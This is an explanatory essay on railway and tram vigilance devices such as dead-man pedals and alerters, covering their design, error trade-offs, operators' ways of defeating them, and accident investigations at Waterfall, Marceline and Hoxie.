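# Vigilance devices and how operators defeat them

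## What a vigilance device is meant to prove

A vigilance device checks whether a vehicle's operator is present, awake and attentive, and warns the operator or stops the vehicle when the check fails. The oldest kind, the dead-man control, is a handle, pedal or switch that stops the machine when the operator lets go. Railways later added alerters, which brake the train if the driver doesn't respond at timed intervals. Carmakers now put sensors in steering wheels and point cameras at drivers' faces for much the same purpose, because many cars can steer themselves but still need a person to supervise them.

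### One person in the cab

A steam locomotive needed a driver and a fireman, who fed the boiler and could nearly always stop the train if the driver collapsed. Electric trains had no boiler, so a railway company could put one man in charge of a train carrying several hundred passengers, with nobody beside him to notice if he fainted.

London's Metropolitan District Railway fitted dead-man switches to two trains in 1903 so that one man could work the cab alone. The Interborough Rapid Transit Company's *Electrical and Automatic Air Brake Equipment Instructions* (1904) required New York's subway motormen to hold down the button on top of the controller handle constantly while the controller was set for forward or backward running, because a raised button let air out of the brake pipe and applied the brakes. A 1912 poster called *The Ghostly Driver* advertised a version that How It Works' *What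 is the dead man's handle?* describes as a flat knob on a spring so weak that the driver's hand could keep the knob down without effort.

On the street tramways the second person was the conductor, who collected fares and signalled to the driver when passengers were safely on or off. By the 1910s American tram companies were losing riders to the private car while their wage bills rose, and removing the conductor was an obvious way to save money. Joseph Bosenbury and Charles Birney designed a small, light tram for a crew of one, and the first of these "safety cars" went to Seattle in 1916. According to the Melbourne Tram Museum's *Birney Safety Cars in Melbourne*, builders in the United States and Canada made more than six thousand over the next two decades. Unions fought one-person cars in many cities, and a standard objection was that passengers would be in danger if the operator fell ill.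 The Birney's designers responded with a sprung controller handle that cut the power and applied the brakes when the operator let go. They also interlocked the door with the controller so the car could not start with the door open. This equipment was part of the commercial case for the car, because without it companies would have found it much harder to defend removing the conductor.

Histories of the dead-man control usually include the Malbone Street wreck in Brooklyn, although such a control would not have prevented it. According to the New York Transit Museum, the Brooklyn Rapid Transit Company put inexperienced workers in operating roles when its motormen went on strike on November 1, 1918. One of them, a dispatcher named Antonio Luciano, had received less than three hours of classroom instruction, when the norm was at least 90 hours of teaching and practice. He took a train into a new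 S-shaped tunnel curve at somewhere between 30 and 40 mph, where the limit was 6 mph. At least 93 people died, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Malbone Street Wreck of 1918* (2018). Luciano was neither ill nor absent, and he walked away from the scene, so a device that detects missing or unconscious drivers would not have been triggered. In the years that followed, the system's trains got what Brownstoner's *Walkabout* calls "better dead man's brakes", along with speedometers and trackside devices that could stop a train. But the Interborough's motormen had already been using dead-man buttons for fourteen years when the wreck happened. The wreck seems to have strengthened the demand for safety equipment of every kind, including dead-man controls.

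### Four facts and their proxies

Luciano's case shows why checking that the driver is there is not enough. "Vigilance" covers at least four separate facts. Presence means someone is there, and responsiveness means they react. Attention means they are following the task, and control means their judgement can change the outcome.

A tram driver approaching a sharp curve may be asleep with her hand resting on the handle, in which case she is present but unresponsive. Or she may be responsive but inattentive, pressing a button promptly whenever a buzzer sounds while she thinks about a quarrel at home and doesn't notice the curve. Even if she is watching the track and sees the curve in good time, she lacks control if the brakes have failed, if nobody has told her the speed limit, or if the tram is already going too fast to slow down. (Debates about automated weapons and other automated systems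 use the phrase "meaningful human control" for a demanding form of control.) In a vehicle with a driver on board, control ordinarily requires attention, attention requires some responsiveness, and both require presence. Presence or responsiveness doesn't prove that the driver is attentive or in control, but most vigilance devices depend on that inference.

No instrument measures attention or control directly, so designers have to infer them from a proxy, a physical quantity that usually accompanies them. A dead-man handle registers downward force, and an alerter registers a button press or some other movement of the controls. Sensors in a steering column measure torque, the twisting force that a driver's hands put on the wheel. A camera records where the eyes and head point.

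*Air Brake and Safety Car Control Equipment*, a maker's manual for the safety cars, contains an early example of the inference going too far. When the operator's hand leaves the handle, air escapes from a control pipe, the motors lose power, the emergency brakes go on, sand drops onto the rails and the doors can be opened by hand. The manual concludes that the operator must stay within reach of the controls and that "he must be attentive to his work", or the car will stop. The first conclusion is reasonable, provided that a hand or foot is doing the pressing. The second does not follow, because the valve responds only to pressure, and a daydreaming operator can hold down a handle as well as an attentive one.

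Accident investigators also have to judge alertness from proxies, and sometimes there are too few. Before dawn on April 13, 1983, a freight train doing 47 mph ran into the back of a standing train at Pacific Junction, Iowa. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation(s) R-83-102* (1983) describes what the Board could learn about the engineer, who died. He should have been running slowly enough to stop short of the other train from a sign more than two miles back. At 47 mph, that distance takes over two and a half minutes. He had not spoken on the radio since an earlier town. His orders did not require him to slow down anywhere after that town, so the train's speed did not show whether he was alert. The crew at the rear of the standing train saw no activity in his cab. Just before the impact, a brakeman heard him swear in apparent surprise, which suggests that he was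 awake at that moment but not whether he had been awake in the minutes before. The Board could not establish whether the crew had been alert. The locomotive had neither a dead-man pedal nor an alerter, and the Board thought that either, especially the alerter, might have prevented the collision.

### What the device has to catch, and how it errs

Several conditions can cause a failure like the one at Pacific Junction, and they leave different traces. The dead-man control was invented for incapacity, as when the operator dies, faints or has a seizure. It works if the operator's hand comes off the handle but fails if the body keeps pressing, as happened with the driver's pedal in the 2003 Waterfall derailment near Sydney. Sleep is harder to detect, since a sleeper can stay upright with a limb resting where it was. Inattention is harder still, because an inattentive operator is awake and can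 hold a handle and answer a buzzer normally.

Deliberate defeat differs from these cases because the operator, who may be fit and watching the line, arranges for something else to supply the signal or disables the device. The signal then carries no information about the operator, even when he falls ill. According to the safety-car manual, the enclosed working parts made the apparatus "most difficult to defeat" and tampering easy to discover. But on freight railways, the National Transportation Safety Board reported, engineers could by 1983 defeat the dead-man pedal so easily that the industry was generally removing it.

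Any device that infers a person's state from a proxy can make two mistakes. A missed detection occurs when the operator is unfit and the device does nothing. A false alarm occurs when the operator is fit and the device warns or brakes anyway. The two are linked because a device must draw a line somewhere. Call the measured signal *s* (the force on a handle, say) and let the device brake whenever *s* falls below a threshold *c*. Then

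- missed-detection rate = P(*s* ≥ *c*, given that the operator is unfit)
- false-alarm rate = P(*s* < *c*, given that the operator is fit)

Raising *c* can never increase the first probability or decrease the second. In a tram, this means fitting a stiffer spring. A limp hand then no longer holds the handle down, but the tired hand of a driver who is wide awake sometimes fails to hold it down too. The weak spring on the poster's handle was more comfortable for the driver, but very little force was enough to hold the handle down. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. To reduce both, a designer needs a different signal that better separates fit operators from unfit ones.

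False alarms mattered on a Birney car. According to the Melbourne Tram Museum, the tram stopped so sharply when the operator let go that standing passengers were liable to end up in a heap at the front. The equipment described in the *Air Brake and Safety Car Control Equipment* manual therefore included ways to avoid needless stops. A foot valve let the operator take his hand off the handle for a while, and the device disengaged once he had braked hard enough to stop the car anyway. Both features are sensible, but the foot valve also gives an unfit operator a second way to satisfy the device.

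The problem is worse because drivers are rarely incapacitated. A Manhattan borough historian has counted at least three times when a dead-man switch worked as intended on the New York subway, in 1927, 1940 and 2010. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driver becomes incapacitated once in 100,000 hours at the controls and that a device brakes wrongly once in 100 hours. Even if the device catches every real case, it will make a thousand false stops for each one, so to drivers it will seem a nuisance that is never right.

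### Why a fit operator stops noticing

Operators can become inattentive without illness or misconduct. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force recruited the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study its radar operators, who watched screens for hours for faint and infrequent signals. In Mackworth's laboratory version of the job, participants watched a clock-like dial whose pointer jumped about once a second. They had to press a button whenever it made a double jump, which happened rarely and at irregular intervals. Sessions usually lasted two hours, but performance had already dropped noticeably after 30 minutes. The radar operators' performance had fallen by some 10 to 15 percent by that point, and the findings led to much shorter shifts. Psychologists call this decline in detections over a long monitoring task the vigilance decrement.

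Researchers disagree about why people detect fewer signals the longer they keep watch. The traditional explanation was that dull work leaves people under-aroused. In 1997 Ian Robertson and colleagues proposed a more specific explanation, mindlessness, in which the task is so repetitive that routine takes over and attention drifts away. In a rival account, watching for rare events is hard work, and detections fall because the effort uses up a limited capacity.

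In 2003, Grier, Warm and colleagues tested the two accounts against each other in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*. They had 64 students play the part of factory inspectors for 50 minutes. Pictures of parts appeared 20 times a minute, each for a fifth of a second. One part in twenty was faulty, with a small dot slightly too far from a large one. Half the students pressed a key for each faulty part. The other half pressed for every good part and held back for the faulty ones, a version of the task that Robertson's group had devised to encourage mindlessness. If that version let the mind withdraw, students should have found it less demanding.

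Detections declined in both groups. The two groups rated the workload almost identically, near the upper end of a 100-point scale and far above the rating that other students gave to a simple card-sorting task. Both groups were distressed and disengaged afterward by the norms of a standard stress questionnaire, and both had grown more worried about their own performance over the session.

This counts against the idea that watchers are comfortable and underworked, but it is weaker evidence against lapses of attention. The students rated their workload only once, at the end, and 16 per group is a small sample from which to conclude that two tasks are equally hard. Someone who keeps drifting off and dragging their attention back might also report that the 50 minutes were exhausting. Still, if the effort account is even partly right, telling operators to try harder is a poor remedy. Grier and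 colleagues suggest making the task easier instead, with more noticeable signals, sound in place of sight where possible, and feedback on performance.

The study's second group also bears on any device that treats regular responses as a sign of attention. Those students pressed the key roughly 800 times, about once every four seconds, and their detection of faults still declined. It declined less than in the other group, but the scoring made their detection look better than it was. Not pressing the key counted as detecting a fault, so a student who fell asleep would have been credited with detecting every faulty part from then on, while also rejecting every good one. The second group rejected good parts far more often than the other group, with a false-alarm rate of 15.8 percent against 3.0 percent. An alarm set to sound after half a minute without a key press would almost certainly never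 have sounded.

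## Controls that must be held down

A dead-man control is held down by a steady force on a sprung handle or pedal. That force is reliable evidence of a fit driver only if nothing else could produce it. In a railway cab, for example, the dead weight of an incapacitated driver's body could hold the control down.

### Handles and pedals

Early tram and subway drivers pressed their handles down, but drivers of Sydney's Tangara trains, which entered service in 1988, kept a T-shaped power handle twisted. A pedal serves the same purpose and leaves both hands free for the throttle, the brake valve and the radio.

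The Interstate Commerce Commission's *Report No. 3290* (1949) describes the pedal on a Santa Fe diesel locomotive built in 1941. It was a metal plate about six inches wide and less than three inches deep, on the cab floor in front of the engineer's seat. While the engineer held it down, air pressure kept a piston inside the brake valve in its normal place. When his foot came up, some of that air escaped and the piston moved. This let air out of the brake pipe that ran the length of the train, which applied the brakes. A pressure-operated switch also cut the diesel engines to idle. If the engineer had already braked hard enough, another valve let him take his foot off the pedal without triggering this response.

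A pedal like this has only two positions, up and down, and any sufficiently heavy object will keep it down. The Tangara's pedal had three. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation*, the driver had to hold it in the middle position, and either too little or too much pressure cut the power and applied the emergency brakes. In the notation used earlier for the measured force *s*, a two-position pedal brakes when *s* falls below a single threshold *c*. A three-position pedal brakes when *s* leaves a band between *c*₁ and *c*₂, so

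- missed-detection rate = P(*c*₁ ≤ *s* ≤ *c*₂, given that the operator is unfit)

The upper limit can catch a driver who slumps forward with his weight over his feet, or a heavy bag on the pedal, but not if the force falls inside the band. A narrower band would miss fewer of these cases, but an alert driver would trip the brakes more often just by shifting in the seat.

A Tangara driver could keep the brakes off with either the pedal or the twisted handle. This let drivers rest a hand by using a foot, but it also meant that an unconscious driver could keep the train running with either control.

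### A slipped foot at Marceline

Before dawn on September 18, 1949, a Santa Fe freight train of 104 cars and a caboose was leaving the yard at Marceline, Missouri, in dense fog. The engineer half rose and leaned out of the cab window to see the signals better, and his foot slipped off the pedal. The train was moving at about 4 mph. The engines dropped to idle and the brakes went on, hard at the front. Couplings between freight cars have some play, so the cars behind kept rolling and closed up on the ones ahead, and the shock ran back to the caboose. The conductor, who was standing by his desk, hit a steel partition post, and his broken glasses cut his left eye so badly that he lost it. The brakeman sitting beside him landed on the floor.

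The Interstate Commerce Commission, which then investigated locomotive accidents, found that the pedal and the engine switch had both worked as intended. The train had stopped before the engineer could get his foot back on the pedal and cancel the braking. The Commission criticised the foothold. The pedal had worn smooth, and the railway had welded bronze ridges three-sixteenths of an inch high along its edges to stop feet from slipping. In tests, when a person of average height leaned out of the window, the ball of the left foot rolled up off the outer edge of the pedal by between half an inch and an inch and three-quarters, which the ridges could not prevent. The Commission told the railway to find a way to keep the engineer's foot in place.

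This was a false alarm, which happened because the engineer lost contact with the pedal while trying to see the signals. A less careful man might have stayed in his seat and guessed what they showed. The injured man was at the other end of the train and had no part in it.

A few seconds' delay before braking would have let the engineer put his foot back. But the same delay applies when a driver really has collapsed, and a train at 117 km/h covers more than 30 metres every second.

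### The derailment near Waterfall

The 6:24 a.m. train from Sydney to Port Kembla was travelling at about 117 km/h when it overturned on January 31, 2003. It was a four-car Tangara with a driver in the front cab, a guard in the rear cab and 47 passengers. The State Rail Authority, which ran the train, relied on the dead-man system and the guard to stop it if the driver became incapacitated.

The train left Waterfall station at 7:12:51, apparently in the normal way, with the power lever in the second or third of its four notches. Shortly after the train cleared the platform, the lever went to full power, earlier than usual, and stayed there. The line runs downhill along a straight with a 75 km/h limit, then turns left into a curve with a 60 km/h limit. About 70 seconds after the lever went to full power, the train entered the curve without having braked. The NSW Ministry of Transport's investigators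 calculated that it might have stayed upright at up to 110 km/h. All four cars rolled onto the adjacent track, and the front two struck the side of a rock cutting. The driver and six passengers died, and everyone else on board was injured.

The investigators had to work out much of this indirectly. The train carried two data loggers, but State Rail had not finished commissioning them and nobody had switched them on. The speeds come from computer simulations and from the signalling system, which had recorded when the train occupied each section of track. Tests found no fault in the track, the motors or the brakes.

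The driver had a reputation for caution and had kept to the limit on the same stretch the day before. He weighed about 118 kg, and his coronary arteries were so badly narrowed that the forensic pathologist would have given this as the cause of death without the crash injuries. The Ministry's investigators thought it highly probable that he had become incapacitated soon after leaving Waterfall. A Special Commission of Inquiry concluded in its interim report of January 2004 that he had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest and that the static weight of his legs had kept the pedal set, according to the summary in NSW State Archives' *Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Accident*. The Commission ruled out deliberate conduct by the driver, defects in the line and any fault in the train apart from the dead-man system.

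The Ministry's investigators also considered sleep. The driver had just returned from five weeks' leave to early-morning shifts, and they thought brief involuntary sleeps would have been plausible even without the medical evidence. Whether he was asleep or dying makes little difference for judging the pedal, because the weight of his legs would have been the same.

The guard could have called the driver on the intercom, rung a bell or applied the emergency brake himself, but he did none of these. He said he had not realised that the train was out of control until it failed to brake at the usual place, and by then it was too late. Trains often ran fast on that stretch. Of 209 trains that passed in the week up to the accident, 77 had covered one section at an average speed that a four-car train could not reach without speeding. State Rail had not trained guards to recognise a runaway train,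 some junior guards were reluctant to challenge a driver about anything, and this guard was probably very tired.

### The weight of a leg

Investigators tested the dead-man equipment from the wrecked train and found it in working order. They then measured the forces on its pedal and those of five other Tangaras. Depending on the pedal, a driver had to press with between 83.8 and 95.6 newtons (N) to set it, but it then stayed set until the force fell to between 39.4 and 54.4 N.

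A mass of one kilogram weighs about 9.8 N, so dividing by 9.8 turns these forces into familiar weights:

- to set the pedal: 83.8 to 95.6 N, the weight of about 8.5 to 9.8 kg
- to keep it from releasing: 39.4 to 54.4 N, the weight of about 4 to 5.5 kg

Engineers call this kind of gap hysteresis, meaning that the threshold depends on the device's current state. It spares drivers from pressing with the full setting force all day. But if a driver collapses after setting the control, his legs need to supply only about half that force to keep it held down.

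A common rule of thumb in biomechanics puts the lower leg and foot at about 6 percent of body mass. For a man of 118 kg that is roughly 7 kg per leg, which is more than any of the six pedals needed. The pedal may bear only part of this weight, depending on how he is sitting and where his feet are.

The investigators therefore had three police volunteers of the driver's height and weight act as sleeping or collapsed drivers in a Tangara simulator, while two synchronised cameras recorded their feet. A person weighing more than 110 kg held the pedal in its set position by leg weight alone when both feet were on it and pushed forward to the wall of the foot well. A volunteer of the driver's build could also do this using one foot, with his legs crossed. Other postures held the pedal in place because a knee lodged under the console or a foot under the heater above the pedal. The investigators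 repeated some scenarios in the non-driving cab of a real Tangara running under similar conditions, which confirmed the simulator results.

These trials are good evidence that the pedal could fail in the way the investigators proposed. They don't show how the driver was sitting when he collapsed, and the station cameras gave no reliable view of his posture. The 110 kg figure also doesn't show that the pedal was safe with lighter drivers, because the simulator volunteers were all as heavy as the dead man. And someone pretending to be unconscious may not go as limp as someone who is.

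The twist handle did better in the same trials, though its spring was far weaker. Volunteers feigning incapacity only sometimes kept it set. The twisting force measured on several handles was only 3.5 to 4.5 N, less than the weight of half a kilogram. The handle probably did better because gravity pulls a limp leg down onto a pedal but doesn't ordinarily twist a limp hand and hold it in that position.

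A stiffer pedal does not solve the problem, because no single spring setting can be light enough for a small driver to hold down and heavy enough to release when a large driver collapses. The lower legs of a 118 kg driver together weigh about 140 N, so a pedal that always released under them would need a release force above that. The lower legs of a 55 kg driver weigh about 65 N, so she would have to add at least 75 N of muscular effort for her whole shift to keep the train moving.

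Drivers already find some pedals too stiff. *Driver-Centred Safety Device*, from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, describes a survey of 950 drivers at the passenger operator Southern. They complained that the pedal took too much force, sat off-centre and had to be worked at an awkward angle, and there was concern that it could cause muscle and joint trouble. Southern used fitting trials with 20 drivers to choose a better position and force. Tangara drivers had reported problems resembling repetitive strain injury from their dead-man system.

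### Fourteen years of warnings

State Rail learned of the fault in the Tangara's first year of service. In November 1988 an instructor in its training unit wrote to the manager of the Tangara project that when he rested his feet well forward on the pedal, the weight of his feet and legs kept it set while the train was under power. He added that jamming his feet under the heater did the same. Both effects appeared again in the trials after the accident.

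State Rail and the manufacturer, Goninan, then corresponded for two years. In December 1990 Goninan said it could not reproduce what the instructor had described. In March 1991, after State Rail wrote again, Goninan conceded that a driver could in theory hold the pedal down by leg weight alone, but said the driver would have to weigh more than 115 kg. At least one State Rail driver later weighed more than that. The letter might have prompted someone to check the medical records for other drivers above that weight, or to test the pedal with a heavy volunteer. The NSW Ministry of Transport's investigators found many later letters, studies and risk assessments about the system's deficiencies, but no improvement in its ability to stop the train. The only change they found was to the direction in which the handle twisted, which State Rail had made to protect drivers' health.

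Press reports of the inquiry, though from a partisan outlet, suggest why the warnings had no effect. The World Socialist Web Site (2003) reported the testimony of an expert named Anderson, who had examined a similar train in 1992 and concluded that the weight of an incapacitated driver's leg could hold the pedal down. He said he had raised the same concern about the Tangaras in 1994 and 1999 and had recommended a second device to check that the driver was alert. A steering committee rejected his advice, insisting that the train's motion would shake an unconscious driver's foot loose. The World Socialist Web Site (2004) later counted at least three reports by consultants and other experts between 1992 and 1996 that called the pedal inadequate.

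A photograph in the Ministry's report, taken on a moving train, shows a seated driver's leg holding the pedal down by its weight, without effort. The committee's argument was plausible, since trains sway and a foot resting on a sprung plate might well slide off, but State Rail could easily have checked it by asking a heavy driver to relax his legs on a moving train.

Goninan's lawyers argued instead that nobody can design a dead-man pedal without limitations, and that State Rail's specification had not required Goninan to try. The conflict between light and heavy drivers lends some support to the first point, but it is a weaker excuse for leaving a known limitation in place for more than a decade. Even after the accident, State Rail seems to have lost track of what it knew. A report dated February 5, 2003, five days after the crash, included a driver's claim that he could override the system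 by wedging a foot under the heater. In its papers on that report, State Rail treated the discovery as new.

Drivers checked the dead-man system's basic operation every day before taking a train out, and every 90 days maintenance staff pressed the pedal until a light came on. The pedals kept passing these checks, which could not have revealed the Waterfall fault because nothing was broken. The pedal set when an awake person pressed it and released when he took his foot away. The danger was that a leg resting on the pedal could keep it set with nobody controlling it. To find that, a tester would have had to set the pedal and then measure the force needed to keep it set.

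Even then, the tester would have had nothing to compare the measurement with. One State Rail drawing gave a minimum force of 73 N to activate the pedal and a maximum of 101 N to deactivate it, but it applied only to earlier cars. The drawing for later cars gave no pedal forces. No document set a minimum release force, which determines whether a limp leg can hold the pedal. State Rail regarded the number of pedal failures as insignificant and scheduled no preventive maintenance for the foot control, but that number covered only broken pedals and didn't show whether a working pedal would respond when a driver collapsed.

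### Sticks and weights

The Waterfall investigators also found signs that people had been deliberately defeating the pedal. Some drivers they interviewed knew, directly or indirectly, of colleagues who wedged the handle of a red signalling flag, part of the cab's equipment, between the desk and the pedal. The investigators had no evidence that the dead driver ever did this. A stick of the right length holds the pedal in its middle position, so the upper limit on pressure did not protect against this method.

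Investigators found wear marks under the desk in the rear cab of the wrecked train, and a flagstick fitted them well. They then examined 29 other randomly chosen Tangara cars and found similar marks in all of them. Eight also had a gum-like substance stuck high in the foot well, apparently to give a stick some grip, and in one of these the gum bore the recent impression of a wooden pole. Maintenance staff might also have made the marks, since investigators heard that they sometimes held the pedal with a flag or something similar while they worked. But the investigators judged that the extent of the marks, together with the gum, pointed more to deliberate circumvention by some drivers.

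That judgement seems reasonable, but the marks are better evidence of how many cars were affected than of how many drivers were responsible. If the sample was random, finding marks in all 29 cars means that probably at least about nine in ten cars in the fleet had them. But drivers move from train to train and the wear had built up over years, so a fairly small number of people could have marked most of the fleet. The marks also don't show how often a Tangara ran with a stick in place, or whether one ever did so with the driver asleep.

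Drivers could defeat the twist handle in the same way. Investigators heard of them using elastic bands and weighted objects such as bags to keep it turned.

American freight crews defeated a simpler dead-man pedal in a simpler way, by putting a heavy object on it. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1989) to Conrail, a large freight railway in the eastern United States, cites a 1987 safety assessment of the company by the Federal Railroad Administration, the national regulator. The assessment reported that the practice was widespread and "not uniformly discouraged". The Board's letter gives no figures, so it isn't clear how widespread it was, but by the regulator's account at least some supervisors tolerated it. Crews in Canada had also tolerated weighted pedals before the Hinton collision of 1986.

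The Board was writing about a collision at Thompsontown, Pennsylvania, on January 14, 1988. Two Conrail freight trains met head-on after the crew of one had evidently fallen asleep and run past the point where they should have stopped. The engineers and brakemen of both trains died. The sleeping crew's locomotive had a dead-man pedal, but it did not stop the train. A weight could have held the pedal down, but so could the engineer's foot. Donald Tepas, an expert on sleep and shift work, told the Board that an engineer could easily keep the pedal down while asleep.

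The National Transportation Safety Board also objected that the pedal kept engineers who used it properly in their seats for the whole trip. They could not move about the cab or relieve the monotony of the job, which made it harder for them to stay awake.

Gravity, an elastic band or a wooden stick can hold the control in place of the driver because the required input never changes. A designer can rule out some substitutes by changing the direction of the force or setting an upper limit on it, but some inert object will still be able to supply any constant input.

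### What these controls do achieve

A dead-man control detects a driver who leaves the controls, falls from the seat or lets go completely, and it reacts at once. That immediate reaction can also be a drawback. At Marceline, the engines went to idle the instant the engineer's foot slipped, and a train of more than 4,000 tons stopped before the engineer could recover.

That speed is the main reason for keeping such controls alongside newer devices. A timed vigilance control could have prevented the Waterfall derailment, but the NSW Ministry of Transport warned that on other stretches of line a train might reach a dangerous speed before even the shortest timer ran out. It concluded that a timed device could not fully replace a dead-man system.

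The Special Commission recommended that every train have at least two independent engineering defences against driver incapacity. The Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator's *Status of Waterfall rail accident recommendations* (2018) lists this recommendation as implemented. The state government responded that Sydney's passenger trains, except for one class due for replacement, had at least two of three defences: a dead-man control, a vigilance control, and trainstops, which brake a train that passes a stop signal.

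Two controls protect much better when releasing either one stops the train than when holding either one keeps it running. Suppose, with invented figures, that a collapsed driver keeps a pedal set one time in ten and a handle set one time in ten, independently. If either is enough to keep the train running, as on the Tangara, the system misses 19 collapses in 100. If each control can stop the train by itself, both have to fail, and the system misses one in 100. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, so a second pedal under the same legs would add very little.

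It is hard to say how often dead-man controls have saved a train. The three known stops on the New York subway are few for more than a century of use, but the historian who counted them gave three as a minimum. When the control works, the train stops with a sick driver aboard, which seldom leads to a public inquiry. Failures like the one at Waterfall do, so published investigations will tend to make dead-man controls look less effective than they are.

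## Alerters that demand a response at intervals

Alerters require the driver to do something at intervals, so steady pressure on a pedal no longer keeps the train running. A motionless driver or a flagstick can hold the pedal down, but neither can release it and press it again.

### The timing cycle

*Railroad Locomotive Safety Standards* (2015), in the US Code of Federal Regulations, defines an alerter as a device that monitors the engineer's use of the controls. If the engineer does nothing until a timer runs out, lights and sounds prompt him to respond. If he doesn't, the alerter triggers a penalty brake application, which stops the train. Any action that the alerter accepts as a response, called a reset, restarts the timer.

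Federal rules now require an alerter on any freight locomotive that leads a train at more than 25 mph. According to the text FindLaw gives for January 2025, the engineer must have a manual reset, typically a button. The timer must also restart when the engineer moves the throttle, the horn handle, the bell switch or the train's air brake handle, uses the dynamic brake (which slows the train by running its motors as generators), or releases the locomotive's own brakes with a separate valve. At least three of these six automatic resets must work at any given time. On locomotives that entered service after early June 2013, a light must come on at least five seconds before the alarm sounds.

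Because the alerter counts ordinary control movements as responses, an engineer who is busy braking for a curve doesn't also have to press a button. Rohter and Jacobius tested such a device for the Federal Railroad Administration in *Test of Alerter/Emergency Braking System* (1990), and stated its premise that regular movement of the controls shows an acceptable level of alertness. But the alerter registers only that a control has moved, so an engineer who opens the throttle on the approach to a red signal restarts the timer just as one who brakes does.

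Designers have also tried easier resets. The simulator Rohter and Jacobius used originally came with an alerter that reset whenever the engineer touched it. They reported that an engineer could defeat that alerter by improvising an electrical short to his seat.

The interval between alarms depends on speed. The federal rule sets it, in seconds, at 2,400 divided by the speed in miles per hour, give or take ten seconds. Below 20 mph it must be between 110 and 130 seconds. For two ordinary speeds this gives

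- at 40 mph: 2,400 ÷ 40 = 60 seconds, in which the train travels 3,520 feet
- at 60 mph: 2,400 ÷ 60 = 40 seconds, in which the train travels 3,520 feet

The speed cancels out, so a train covers two-thirds of a mile between the last reset and the alarm at any speed above 20 mph. At 60 mph, the ten-second tolerance changes that distance by up to 880 feet either way, so a compliant alerter could sound after anything from 2,640 to 4,400 feet.

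The formula covers only the distance the train travels before the alarm. The train keeps moving while the alarm sounds, and then needs a stopping distance that increases roughly with the square of its speed. The alerter that Rohter and Jacobius tested gave the engineer 23 seconds of warnings before it applied the brakes. At 60 mph, those warnings add about 2,000 feet, so a train with an unconscious engineer could run for more than a mile before its brakes began to act.

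Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Automated monitoring* section, each passenger railroad sets its own alerter timing, taking into account its trains' maximum speed and the capabilities of its signal system.

### The German pedal

Germany's Sifa, short for *Sicherheitsfahrschaltung* (roughly "safety driving circuit"), combines an alerter with a dead-man control. *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit* (Peter, Fuchs and colleagues, 1983) describes the version that the German Federal Railway used. The driver held down a pedal or one of several hand controls, but had to release it briefly at least every 30 seconds. If he didn't, a lamp came on at 30 seconds, a horn sounded at 32.5 seconds, and the train braked automatically at 35 seconds. Letting go for more than five seconds also applied the emergency brakes. The brakes would therefore apply soon after a driver fell off his seat, or within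 35 seconds of his last release if his leg stayed on the pedal.

This timing did not change with speed, so faster trains travelled further without a check on the driver. In 35 seconds, a train covers about 580 metres at 60 km/h and about 1,560 metres at 160 km/h.

At Waterfall, the train reached the curve about 70 seconds after the power lever was moved to full. If the driver collapsed just after moving the lever and his legs then kept the pedal still, a Sifa would have braked the train within 35 seconds, with about half the time still left. The train had to slow by only 7 km/h to reach the speed at which the investigators thought it might have stayed upright.

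The American formula is less reassuring. At the 117 km/h (73 mph) that the train eventually reached, the interval would be 33 seconds. But the train was still gathering speed, and the rule refers to "track speed", which could also mean the limit on the line. For the 75 km/h limit on that stretch, the interval is about 51 seconds, and the outcome would then depend on the length of the warning. With a 23-second warning, the brakes would have come on when the train was already in the curve, but with a five-second warning they would have had about 14 seconds to act.

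### Resets that nobody made at Hoxie

At about 2:28 a.m. on August 17, 2014, a southbound Union Pacific freight train passed a stop signal at Hoxie, Arkansas, and hit a northbound train head-on. Two crew members died. The collision destroyed the event recorder on the leading southbound locomotive, so investigators used a recorder and a camera on a locomotive behind it.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015) describes a fault that let an automatic horn reset the alerter. American trains have to sound two long blasts, a short one and another long one at public road crossings. Because engineers do this so often, many locomotives have a horn sequencer, which repeats the pattern after the engineer presses a switch. The engineer at Hoxie turned his on nearly five minutes before the collision and left it running for 4 minutes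 and 6 seconds. During that time he changed the throttle once. He took no action after passing an approach signal, which warns that the next signal may require a stop.

The Administration then tested another locomotive from the same series. Each horn blast restarted its alerter, although the engineer had triggered only the first blast. The 40 locomotives in the series were more than 20 years old, and the factory had wired their sequencers this way. The Administration calculated that, without these restarts, the alerter could have sounded during two periods while the sequencer was operating and braked the train if the engineer had not responded.

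The Administration could not say whether an alarm would have prevented the collision. The evidence did not rule out that the engineer was resetting the leading locomotive's alerter by hand. He switched the sequencer off 44 seconds before impact, and the alerter's interval at 45 mph is 53 seconds, so even a correctly wired alerter would not have sounded in that time. The National Transportation Safety Board had also not yet determined the cause.

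Nobody set out to defeat this alerter. When a person had to work the horn handle for every blast, the sound of the horn was reasonable evidence that someone was at the controls. The sequencer produced the blasts automatically, but the alerter was still wired to count each one as an action by the engineer. The federally required test before departure would probably have missed this fault. The tester lets the timer run out and checks that the brakes go on, and they would have gone on as long as the horn was silent. The daily checks on Sydney's pedals had a similar gap.

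When the manufacturer built these locomotives, no federal rule covered the interaction between horn sequencers and alerters. In 2015 the Administration held that its newer alerter rule, which would apply to older freight locomotives from January 2017, prohibited such resets because the rule required direct action by the engineer. Union Pacific modified all 40 locomotives. The Administration knew of no others with the fault, but it asked every freight railroad to check that no automatic system was resetting its alerters. Herrmann's *Technical Bulletin MP&E 18-01* later gave federal inspectors guidance on enforcing the part of the rule that covers the horn.

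### Responding while half asleep

Removing automatic resets ensures that a response comes from the driver, but he may still not be properly awake. Researchers at the University of Marburg studied this in the 1970s with the Sifa, whose designers had presented correct operation as a guarantee of the driver's fitness for service. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Indicators and Operational Analysis of a Train Vigilance Monitoring Device* (Fruhstorfer, Langanke and colleagues, 1977) is an early account of the project. The researchers recorded how drivers worked the device on an electric locomotive. They also compared its operation with brain waves and eye movements in a laboratory and in cars on monotonous drives. They concluded that locomotive drivers develop a spontaneous rhythm that lets them operate the device correctly even when their vigilance is low.

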